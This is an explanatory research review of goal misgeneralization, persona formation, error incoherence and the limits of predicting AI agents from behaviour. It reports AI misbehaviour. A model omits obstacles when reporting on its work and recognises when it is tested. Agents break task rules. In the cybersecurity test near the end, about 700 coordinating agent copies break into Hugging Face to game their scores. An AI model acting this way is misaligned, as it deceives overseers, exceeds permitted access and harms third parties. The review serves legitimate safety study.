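The most direct test of the idea is to change what a model learns early and see how the finished assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining data. Descriptions of bad behaviour made the later assistant behave worse, and descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. The persona account predicts the direction of both effects but not their size.

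Studies of model internals also suggest that personas form early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" from early copies of OLMo-3, an open language model. Adding these directions to the finished model's activations changed its behaviour, even after three further stages of training. DPO, the stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, accounted for most of the suppression of such traits. The study concludes that pretraining forms the persona and later training only adjusts how strongly it appears.

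This resembles the persistence of early values in the maze, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour. The maze agents kept choosing objects with features they had learned to value in the first stage. The language model retained a direction that researchers could use to bring out a trait, but it might not show the trait without their help. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that probes detect emotion equally well in models before and after they are trained to follow instructions, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. But a network trained on human writing would probably encode emotion whether or not its later behaviour came from a persona.

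#### Where the persona account may fail

The main practical weakness of this account is that many different characters could give the same answer. Bad medical advice could come from someone malicious, sarcastic or ignorant, and each would behave differently in other situations. The account leaves open how much weight a model gives each possibility, so it is easier to use for explaining a result than for predicting one. The model may not even have a single character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers could be a patchwork, with some values that nobody intended.

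Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it might have alien goals and play the Assistant only while that serves them. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to use. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism could learn to switch to whichever persona held a user's attention, even if none of the personas aimed to keep users engaged.

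In one of their experiments, the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The prompt was an unfinished user message which said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result of the toss. Asked to continue it, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pretrained network behind it showed no such preference across many versions of the test. An observer who understood the Assistant's character could have guessed which outcome it would favour, but might not have expected that character to influence the user's words.

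The persona account could become less reliable as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play superhuman chess from reward alone, without imitating a human character, so a language model could in principle acquire aims that don't belong to any persona. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that the account had become less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression, not a measurement. If a simple persona-switching mechanism did develop, they expect its aim would be easy to predict from the reward that produced it. An observer would then learn more by studying that reward than the Assistant's character.

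## Does more varied training make abstractions reliable?

If training history shapes an agent's goals, developers may be able to choose a history that produces the goal they want. The obvious method is to vary the training situations so that features that merely accompany the goal no longer reliably predict it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels made a large difference.

Varied training can rule out many unintended rules quickly. If a million unintended rules compete with the intended one, and each leads to the right behaviour in a random half of all levels, only about one of the million will still fit after 20 levels. But if the lamp stands over the parcel in every corridor that the developers' program can generate, the rule "go to the lamp" will still fit after a billion levels.

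Researchers disagree about whether developers can, in practice, vary everything that an unintended rule might depend on. If they can, developers can train for reliability. If agents keep meeting situations that separate features nobody thought to vary independently in training, more training may make failures rarer, but it can't guarantee that they stop.

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed the "diversity hypothesis", an early form of the optimistic view. It holds that a network forms interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training is diverse enough at that level. They trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of game levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on levels they hadn't seen, and their features were easier to interpret.

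Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels that varied widely in layout but always had the coin next to the wall, and the agents ignored the coin. The diversity hypothesis is consistent with this result only because it specifies diversity "at that level". It is useful for prediction only if someone can say beforehand which features vary across a set of levels. It also concerns which features people can recognise, rather than which ones the agent acts on.

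### Carrying a rule to larger tasks

An agent can also cope with new situations by ignoring detail, because it may then group a situation it has never met with ones it already knows. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) proves a limit on how much reward such an agent can lose when it starts from states that never occurred in training.

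The main example is based on the children's game of hot and cold. An agent looks for a goal on an endless grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time. It never sees its position, but after each move it receives the signal "warm" if it has moved closer to the goal and "cold" if it has moved away. In training it starts within three steps of the goal, and in the main test it starts 50 steps away.

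If a step up and a step right were both warm, the goal lies above and to the right, whether it is three steps away or 50. The agent only needs to know which of eight directions to head in, and it can work that out from its last few steps. It forms its abstraction by remembering only the last k steps, so it treats all histories that end in the same k steps as one state. Each remembered step has eight possible values (four moves, each with one of two signals), so a one-step memory allows eight states, a four-step memory up to 4,096, and an eight-step memory almost 17 million.

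The researchers listed the memories that could arise from the training starts and counted how often each move was best after each memory. The agent then chose its moves in proportion to these counts, or at random if its current memory wasn't on the list. In the test, a memory of one or two steps did badly because it contained too little information about direction. Four steps worked much better. With longer memories the agent made more mistakes again, mostly when its memory wasn't on the list.

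An agent that starts three steps from the goal can get at most three warm signals in a row unless it first walks away, while one that starts 50 steps away can get long runs of them. A long memory therefore contains information about the agent's distance from the goal, and training covered only short distances. With a short enough memory, the agent made more mistakes at longer distances, but the number of mistakes per step of distance did not increase.

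Mustakim and Lehnert's theorem separates the two causes of error. If J* is the expected reward of the best policy in the test and J is the agent's,

J* − J ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ (A + B)

The approximation error, A, measures how badly the agent's groups describe the rewards and transitions of the test task. The other error, B, measures how far the grouped version of the training task differs from the grouped version of the test task. The sum includes the errors once along the path of the best policy and once along the agent's own, so errors in states that neither policy visits do not add to it. More groups can reduce A but may increase B, because training may not have covered every group. Under some further assumptions, the expected loss first falls and then rises as the number of groups grows.

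The limit is too loose to guarantee that an agent will perform well on long tasks. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per step, and its groups predict every reward correctly but put 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next state. If the discount γ is 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 points in total, and the theorem limits its loss to 1.8. If γ is 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100 points, but the limit is 198, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible loss.

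In a second example, an agent starts somewhere in a long corridor, sees a sign pointing left or right towards the goal, and sees nothing informative after that. If it trains with both signs and remembers only which one it saw, it can reach the goal from any distance, so its training doesn't need to vary the distance. But if it trains only from two different distances on the same side of the goal, it sees just one of the signs and doesn't learn how to respond to the other.

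In both examples, the researchers picked the abstraction themselves, which leaves open how an agent could learn one. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), agents learned to plan using only the few aspects of a state relevant to what they were about to do, which significantly improved their performance outside the training tasks. This focus does not prevent another failure described in the thesis, where planning agents that generate their own subgoals often accept ones that are impossible to reach. Adding a component that learned to reject such subgoals improved several kinds of agent.

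A small abstraction can also be wrong. "Go to the lamp" needs as many groups as "go to the parcel" and carries over to a longer corridor just as well. In the theorem, this mistake would make A large, because groups that leave out the parcel predict the rewards badly once the lamp and parcel are apart. But nobody could measure that from training in which the two were always together.

### Searching for the levels that reveal a wrong goal

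Training can favour one of two equally simple rules only if it includes situations where they differ and gives those situations enough weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how to do this without knowing the unintended rule in advance. In its main example, which resembles Elliott and colleagues' mouse maze, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

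Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, and a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0 instead of 1 in those levels. Its average reward is only 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average reward, it could stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere can count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that distinguish the intended and unintended goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average reward.

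Their alternative uses regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and training tries to minimise that regret. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in the revealing levels, so the adversary concentrates on them, however rare they are. If training gets within 0.02 of the smallest possible worst regret, the agent's expected reward will be at most 0.02 below the best possible on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

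An adversary that looked only for low rewards could pick mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese at all, which would teach the mouse nothing. Regret is zero in such a maze, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can construct, and it requires the reward to be correct in all of them. If the cheese is in the corner in every available maze, minimising regret can't ensure that the agent learns to seek the cheese rather than the corner.

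#### How well it worked

The researchers compared ordinary training with several regret-based methods in three grid worlds, varying the share of revealing levels from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000. The table shows roughly how many revealing levels ordinary training needed before the agent pursued the intended goal.

| World | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Revealing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
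| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

All the regret-based methods worked in the first world when only 1 per cent of the levels were revealing. The best method used an adversary that stored high-regret levels and made small random edits to them, and it calculated each level's best possible reward exactly. This method kept the agent pursuing the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing.

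According to the theorem, the rarity of revealing levels shouldn't matter, but the weaker methods failed when those levels were too rare. An adversary that can only replay levels has to come across a revealing one first. When the researchers allowed edits to create revealing levels, training could succeed even though the original mixture contained none.

Regret is also hard to estimate. Developers of practical systems seldom know the best possible reward, so the more realistic methods instead used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. In the revealing levels of the third world, chests are scarce and an agent is unlikely to do well by luck. If it has never opened more than one of three chests, its estimated regret for opening one is zero, so the adversary skips the levels that it should choose. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

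For a language-model agent, both problems are much harder. Nobody can generate every situation it might meet, or calculate the best possible result of a month's work for a company. Newly trained opponents kept beating repaired KataGo networks, which suggests that an adversary can find many weaknesses and still miss others.

### Unfamiliar games

Language models train on far more varied material than these small agents, so they can show what variety achieves at a larger scale. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests them on turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to find out what its moves do and what the goal is by playing. The foundation keeps a set of games hidden so that agents can't memorise them. People can solve all of the games.

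When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent, as The Decoder reported. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on comparable terms. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

The comparable score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. This harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the standard harness, extra reasoning raised the score from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. With the other harness, the scores at those settings were 98.4 and 98.6 per cent.

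Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes the higher figure to the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provided good evidence that the harness matters. It reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories had tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. However, a change of harness can't explain the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent, so the models must have improved a great deal too. An observer who knew the model but not its harness could still have misjudged Astra's score by 37 points.

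These results are compatible with the hot-and-cold experiment, where a longer memory made the agent worse. That agent treated every distinct memory as a separate state, whereas Astra seems to compress what it remembers, so its abstraction can stay small even when its history is long. ARC Prize describes Astra as turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics written as logical rules in its own shorthand. In one game, its notes recorded the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and the controls that operated them.

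Notes like these could help an observer predict Astra's next moves if the model relies on them. Researchers could test this by altering a rule in the notes and checking whether the moves change accordingly. The higher-scoring harness also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize calls opaque, so the readable notes may leave out more of what determines the model's behaviour. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the symbolic models, which he has long advocated, but considers their robustness the main unanswered question.

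#### Competence without a test of goals

Astra's results are strong evidence that its competence extends to new games, but much weaker evidence about its goals. An agent that pursues the wrong objective in one of these games fails to complete the level, so it can try something else. The mouse that heads for the corner cannot do this, because its policy no longer changes after training. Working out what a game rewards also differs from pursuing what a user intends when the two conflict. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's caution that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

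Later models have become more capable without a matching improvement in conduct. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. More varied training may not separate "behave well" from "behave well when tested". If an agent can recognise every training and test situation as such, both rules fit all of them equally, however much the situations differ in other ways.

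### Unfamiliar tools and longer jobs

A model that does well in games can still struggle with unfamiliar equipment. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself. It was then tested in scenes with a different layout, lighting and other details. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, which had been almost perfect in the games, scored 46.1.

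All nine models earned full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, so navigation carried over well to the new scenes. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked only five dishes. The robot's grip was a persistent problem, which suggests that the models had never mastered these tasks, rather than mastering them in the practice scenes and losing the skill in new ones. Scores from the practice scenes would help show which happened.

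Better tools can also make up for some missing skill. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve gave Astra improved control software, and Astra stood three bottles upright in ten out of ten attempts instead of five. The sample is small, but the result agrees with those from different harnesses.

Artificial Analysis also gave the models a dish and told them it was fragile. Seven of the nine broke it at least once. They may have given too little weight to the warning, or they may simply have been unable to control the hand. A better grip should help with the second problem but not necessarily the first.

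Long office jobs remain difficult even with familiar tools. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports on GDPx, a benchmark of realistic tasks in 11 fields, with an eight-hour limit per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra 9.6 per cent, although safety filters lowered both scores. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the models broke at least one of the task's rules. An overseer could confidently predict from this that a model would break some rule next time, but couldn't tell which rule or why.

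### How to settle the question

None of these tests of language models controls the training data, so they can't show how much of the success came from variety. A better experiment would train a series of otherwise similar agents on increasingly varied tasks, with the developers free to vary anything they thought relevant. A separate team would then search for situations in which each agent remained competent but pursued an unintended goal. This team would need to be able to construct situations that the developers' programs could not.

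If more varied training made such failures steadily harder to find, until a large search found none, that would support the view that developers can train for reliability. The opposing view would gain support if the team kept finding failures with about the same effort, each involving another feature that the developers hadn't varied.

Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 could provide a test that takes fewer resources. Two possible objectives would call for the same actions in the early levels but different actions in a later one, where the game would stop showing whether the agent had succeeded. The agent could no longer find the intended objective by trial and error, and researchers could compare its choice with people's choices in the same game.

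## Do failures become more consistent or more erratic as agents grow more capable?

An agent will still fail at some tasks however varied its training, and the way it fails affects what an overseer can predict. If it makes the same mistake every time, the failure is easy to anticipate once somebody has found it. But a consistent failure can mean that the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal, like the corridor agent that always walks to the lamp. If an agent fails differently on each attempt, nobody can foresee the individual failures, but they are unlikely to be part of a plan.

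Some alignment researchers expect capable agents to fail consistently, because an agent can't finish a long, difficult task without holding on to a goal. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite in 2023. His "hot mess" theory holds that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested this idea on language models.

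### Bias and variance

The researchers ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual runs scatter around that average. If an agent fails a pass-or-fail test with probability q, the split is

q = q² + q(1 − q)

where q² is the squared bias and q(1 − q) is the variance. "Error incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table works it out for four imaginary agents.

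| Agent | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 4 tasks in 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails every task 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Fails every task 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Fails every task once in 1,000 runs | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 99.9% |

The top two agents fail equally often, but an overseer can list only the first one's failures in advance. The bottom three rows show that if an agent fails equally often on every task, a lower failure rate is enough to make its errors more incoherent by this measure.

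For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for a probability for each answer and used a logarithmic version of the bias-variance split. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another. Its average error is the mean of −log 0.9 and −log 0.1, which is 1.20. The geometric mean of the two predictions, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, is 0.5 for each option. The error of that average prediction, 0.69, counts as bias and the remaining 0.51 as variance, so the error incoherence is 42 per cent. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.3 every time would have the same average error, but all of it would be bias, because a model that is uncertain to the same degree in every run counts as consistent.

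### Longer reasoning and more actions

The tasks included science questions (from the GPQA test), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. For the programming problems, each test of the finished code counted as a separate pass or fail.

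The most robust finding was that errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming and safety questions, though the evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker because the paper shows only the sets with a noticeable trend. In an extreme case that the researchers picked as an illustration, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection on almost every run.

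The programming result is not just a consequence of models making more random mistakes on harder tasks, although one reader objected that it is trivial for that reason. Random mistakes also add to bias. If an agent makes a fatal slip on 1 per cent of its steps, it fails about 10 per cent of ten-step tasks and 63 per cent of hundred-step tasks. On a pass-or-fail test, its error incoherence would fall from 90 per cent on the shorter tasks to 37 per cent on the longer ones.

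Longer reasoning also tends to go with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found much higher incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this pattern may come from the questions rather than the models, because a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of a question's answers, while a long one could support any of them. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how models work, but an overseer can still take unusually long reasoning as a sign that another run might end differently.

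*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines how agents fail at long tasks. Across 11 model families, successful runs on a given task tended to use tools in similar ways. When a model failed a task it could sometimes do, it usually drifted away from this pattern gradually rather than making one decisive early mistake. Models that always failed a task varied less in how closely they followed the pattern, as one would expect if they lacked the ability and kept taking the same wrong path. The claim that drift causes failure assumes that differences between runs are random. If it does, an overseer who can't predict an erratic failure beforehand may still see it coming partway through.

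Correcting errors along the way should also help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. With a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging eight answers would cut incoherence from 60 to about 16 per cent. But an agent can't average over eight attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more coherent, except in Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than that of natural variation in reasoning length.

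### Larger models

The effect of model size on coherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became more coherent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

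An even improvement alone could produce that rise, as it does in the table when the failure rate drops from 40 to 10 per cent. The logarithmic version behaves similarly. The rise is therefore poor evidence that larger models become more erratic. On the easy questions, by contrast, the remaining errors must have become concentrated in particular questions or wrong answers, which makes them easier to anticipate.

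RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, complained that the study emphasised the cases where incoherence rose, although in most experiments it fell or stayed the same as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear rise. But those two were a survey and a toy problem.

In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on this measure of coherence. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that this may only mean intelligent entities have more goals. Google, for example, has thousands of goals to a thermostat's one, but may pursue each of them skilfully.

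In the toy problem, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. However, the networks always chose their most probable output, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical, and the variance is between starting points. If the starting points surrounded the goal evenly, a network that always stopped halfway to it would have high variance and almost no bias, but it would be perfectly predictable.

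### What the measure leaves out

RobertM also asked why a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone. If the bias figure is already squared, these are almost exactly the numbers for the agent in the table that fails once in 1,000 runs. Its errors are 99.9 per cent incoherent, yet it would still fail about 1,000 times in a million runs. The measure doesn't record whether, in a failed run, the agent lost its place and stopped or skilfully carried out a harmful plan.

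Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be much safer, because any wrong goal would be unlikely to persist across copies of the model or over time. Incoherence grows with length, which gives this some support. But Hägele and colleagues compared the final results of separate runs, and did not test whether errors within a run serve a common purpose. The team has accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name. One member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and the team revised its summary to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors.

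Some of the variance may also be predictable. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs. If a model reliably gives one answer after some examples and a different one after others, the measure counts the difference as variance, but an observer who knew which examples led to which answer could predict it. The fine-tuned models that misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data show that such patterns exist. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a skilled opponent could look like a hot mess.

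RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about agents that behave well in tests but pursue their own goals elsewhere. RobertM complained that the study more or less assumes such agents don't exist, and told a commenter that they would look friendly and erratic while researchers were measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such an agent would have high bias, because it would consistently produce a particular wrong outcome. RobertM is right about the measurement, since the results can't show an agent's bias in situations that researchers haven't tested.

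Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and it matters even more for agents. The researchers worry that if developers train an agent on a flawed objective, bias will come to dominate as the agent improves, because it will get better at achieving the wrong thing. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking.

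### Consistent preferences

Other evidence suggests that larger language models become more consistent in what they favour. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000 and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. The researchers repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of them. They then gave every outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit

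P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Like the scores that described the maze agents' preferences, these values can represent only preferences that form a consistent ranking.

For GPT-4o, the fitted values predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for random answers. Both the fit and the consistency of the rankings improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with a quarter if coin flips had settled each pair. Linear probes could barely recover the values from the activations of a small Llama model, but in larger models they did almost as well as the fitted values themselves.

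Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems in a meaningful sense. One objection is that the models had to choose even if they had no preference. The method partly allows for this by presenting each pair of options in both orders, so a model that always picked the option labelled "A" would come out as indifferent. Such a model would still be entirely predictable, so indifference on this scale doesn't mean erratic behaviour. A stronger objection is that a consistent ranking in short, forced choices may not carry over to other kinds of question, let alone to actions. A model could also learn from ordinary text that people would rather have $5,000 than a mug, without being disposed to pursue either.

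These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues combined 20 answers for each pair of outcomes, which averages out much of the variation between runs that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically in a long task. An overseer could then predict the agent's goals more reliably than the success of a particular attempt. Unreliable execution gives less protection than it may seem to, because an agent with a stable preference can eventually succeed if it gets enough attempts.

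### Many copies of one agent

Companies often run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of misbehaving, about ten will misbehave at any given time. If instead a shared circumstance sets off every copy, and it arises 1 per cent of the time, usually none will misbehave, but occasionally all 1,000 will. The average rate is the same in both cases, and tests of one copy at a time could give identical scores for error incoherence.

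In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. Some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

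About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model. At the attack's height, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Someone who knew how the early participants had behaved could have predicted what most later arrivals would do. This looks much more like a shared disposition than unrelated accidents. The agents were also pursuing a passing score instead of the task it was meant to measure, which fits the warning from Hägele and colleagues about flawed objectives.

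The message board also let the agents benefit from their differences. When one agent found something that worked, hundreds could copy it, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. If each of 700 agents had a 1 per cent chance of making some discovery, the chance that at least one would make it would be 99.9 per cent. Agents whose individual attempts are erratic can therefore still carry out a plan together if they share an aim and can pass on their successes.

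However, the 700 agents were not independent trials, because they read each other's messages and some assigned work to others. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they treated these messages as instructions. The high rate of joining also applies only to agents that found the board. Many never did, and 700 is at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents. The report also describes one agent that found the board but judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

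A single incident can't show whether more capable models behave more consistently, because it offers no comparison with less capable models under the same conditions. The investigators were also not asked to determine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

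The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle why they continued. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay about the incident, points out that if an agent had stopped, people could have said just as plausibly that it understood the limits of its authority and respected them. An explanation that fits either outcome doesn't help predict which will occur. Researchers could measure how often the agents go beyond their task by putting fresh copies in similar situations, with and without messages from other agents. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the model mainly responsible because they had no way to run it.

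## What an overseer can predict from behaviour, internals and tests

Overseers, like the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, often have plenty of evidence about an agent's past behaviour but must decide about conditions it hasn't encountered. Some can also examine the agent's internals or build tests for it.

### The limits of watching an agent

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much anyone could infer from behaviour alone. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent always picks the action it expects to do best on a measure the observer knows. The agent's causal model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action in its training environment, a property they call grounding. The observer has unlimited records, including the results of actions the agent tried and gave up.

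Their example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. After training, a second drug comes into use that holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments worked in training, and which would work at level 1 according to two models the agent might have.

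| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works at level 1, first model | Works at level 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

Both models fit the training records perfectly. In training, B works for 60 per cent of patients and A for 40 per cent, so an agent with either model prescribes B. Once everyone is at level 1, an agent with the first model expects B to work for 80 per cent and A for 20 per cent, and still prescribes B. An agent with the second model expects A to work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent, so it switches to A.

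The observer can still set limits on what the agent believes. Types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so their results won't change. They make up 40 per cent of patients, and B works for all of them and A for half. Nobody has seen the other 60 per cent at level 1, so the agent may believe anything about them. It could expect B to work for 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and A for 20 to 80 per cent. B's expected advantage over A therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

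In general, the observer can rule out A only if B's worst case is better than A's best case:

P(level 1 and B works) > P(level 1 and A works) + P(level 0)

Suppose a share q of the training cases already had the new condition, and B's success rate in those cases was higher than A's by g. The inequality then becomes q > 1/(1 + g). In the example g is 0.5, so more than two thirds of the training patients would have to be at level 1, instead of two fifths. Even if B always worked at level 1 and A never did, the share would have to be above one half, so the condition would not really be new. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the inequality fails, two models fit the records but lead to different choices, so a cleverer analysis of the same records wouldn't help.

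#### What tightens the limits

Knowledge of causes helps most in predicting the agent's choice. In the example, the choice is hard to predict because a hidden factor, the patient's type, may affect both blood pressure and the response to treatment. If the agent knew that no hidden factor affected both, it would expect the success rates at level 1 to apply to everyone, and the observer could be sure that it would prescribe B. Bellot and colleagues also work through a weaker assumption, that no hidden factor affects both once a third variable is taken into account. This tightens the limits but may still not determine which treatment the agent would choose.

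Training in several environments also helps the observer predict what the agent will do. Suppose the new situation changes both blood pressure and diet, and each already had its new value in 60 per cent of training cases, independently of the other. Both had their new values in only 36 per cent of cases, which is too few for the observer to predict anything. If the agent also trained in an environment where everyone had the new diet, 60 per cent of the cases there had both new values, and the observer can make a prediction if the treatments' success rates differ by more than two thirds.

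The next table shows how the limits change under weaker assumptions. An observer can rule out a treatment only if one of the numbers in its row is above zero.

| What the observer can assume | Least possible advantage of B over A | Least possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded and everyone moves to level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
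| The agent pursues its own measure, which agrees with at least 90% of observed successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about the change except that 90% of the new patients are at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
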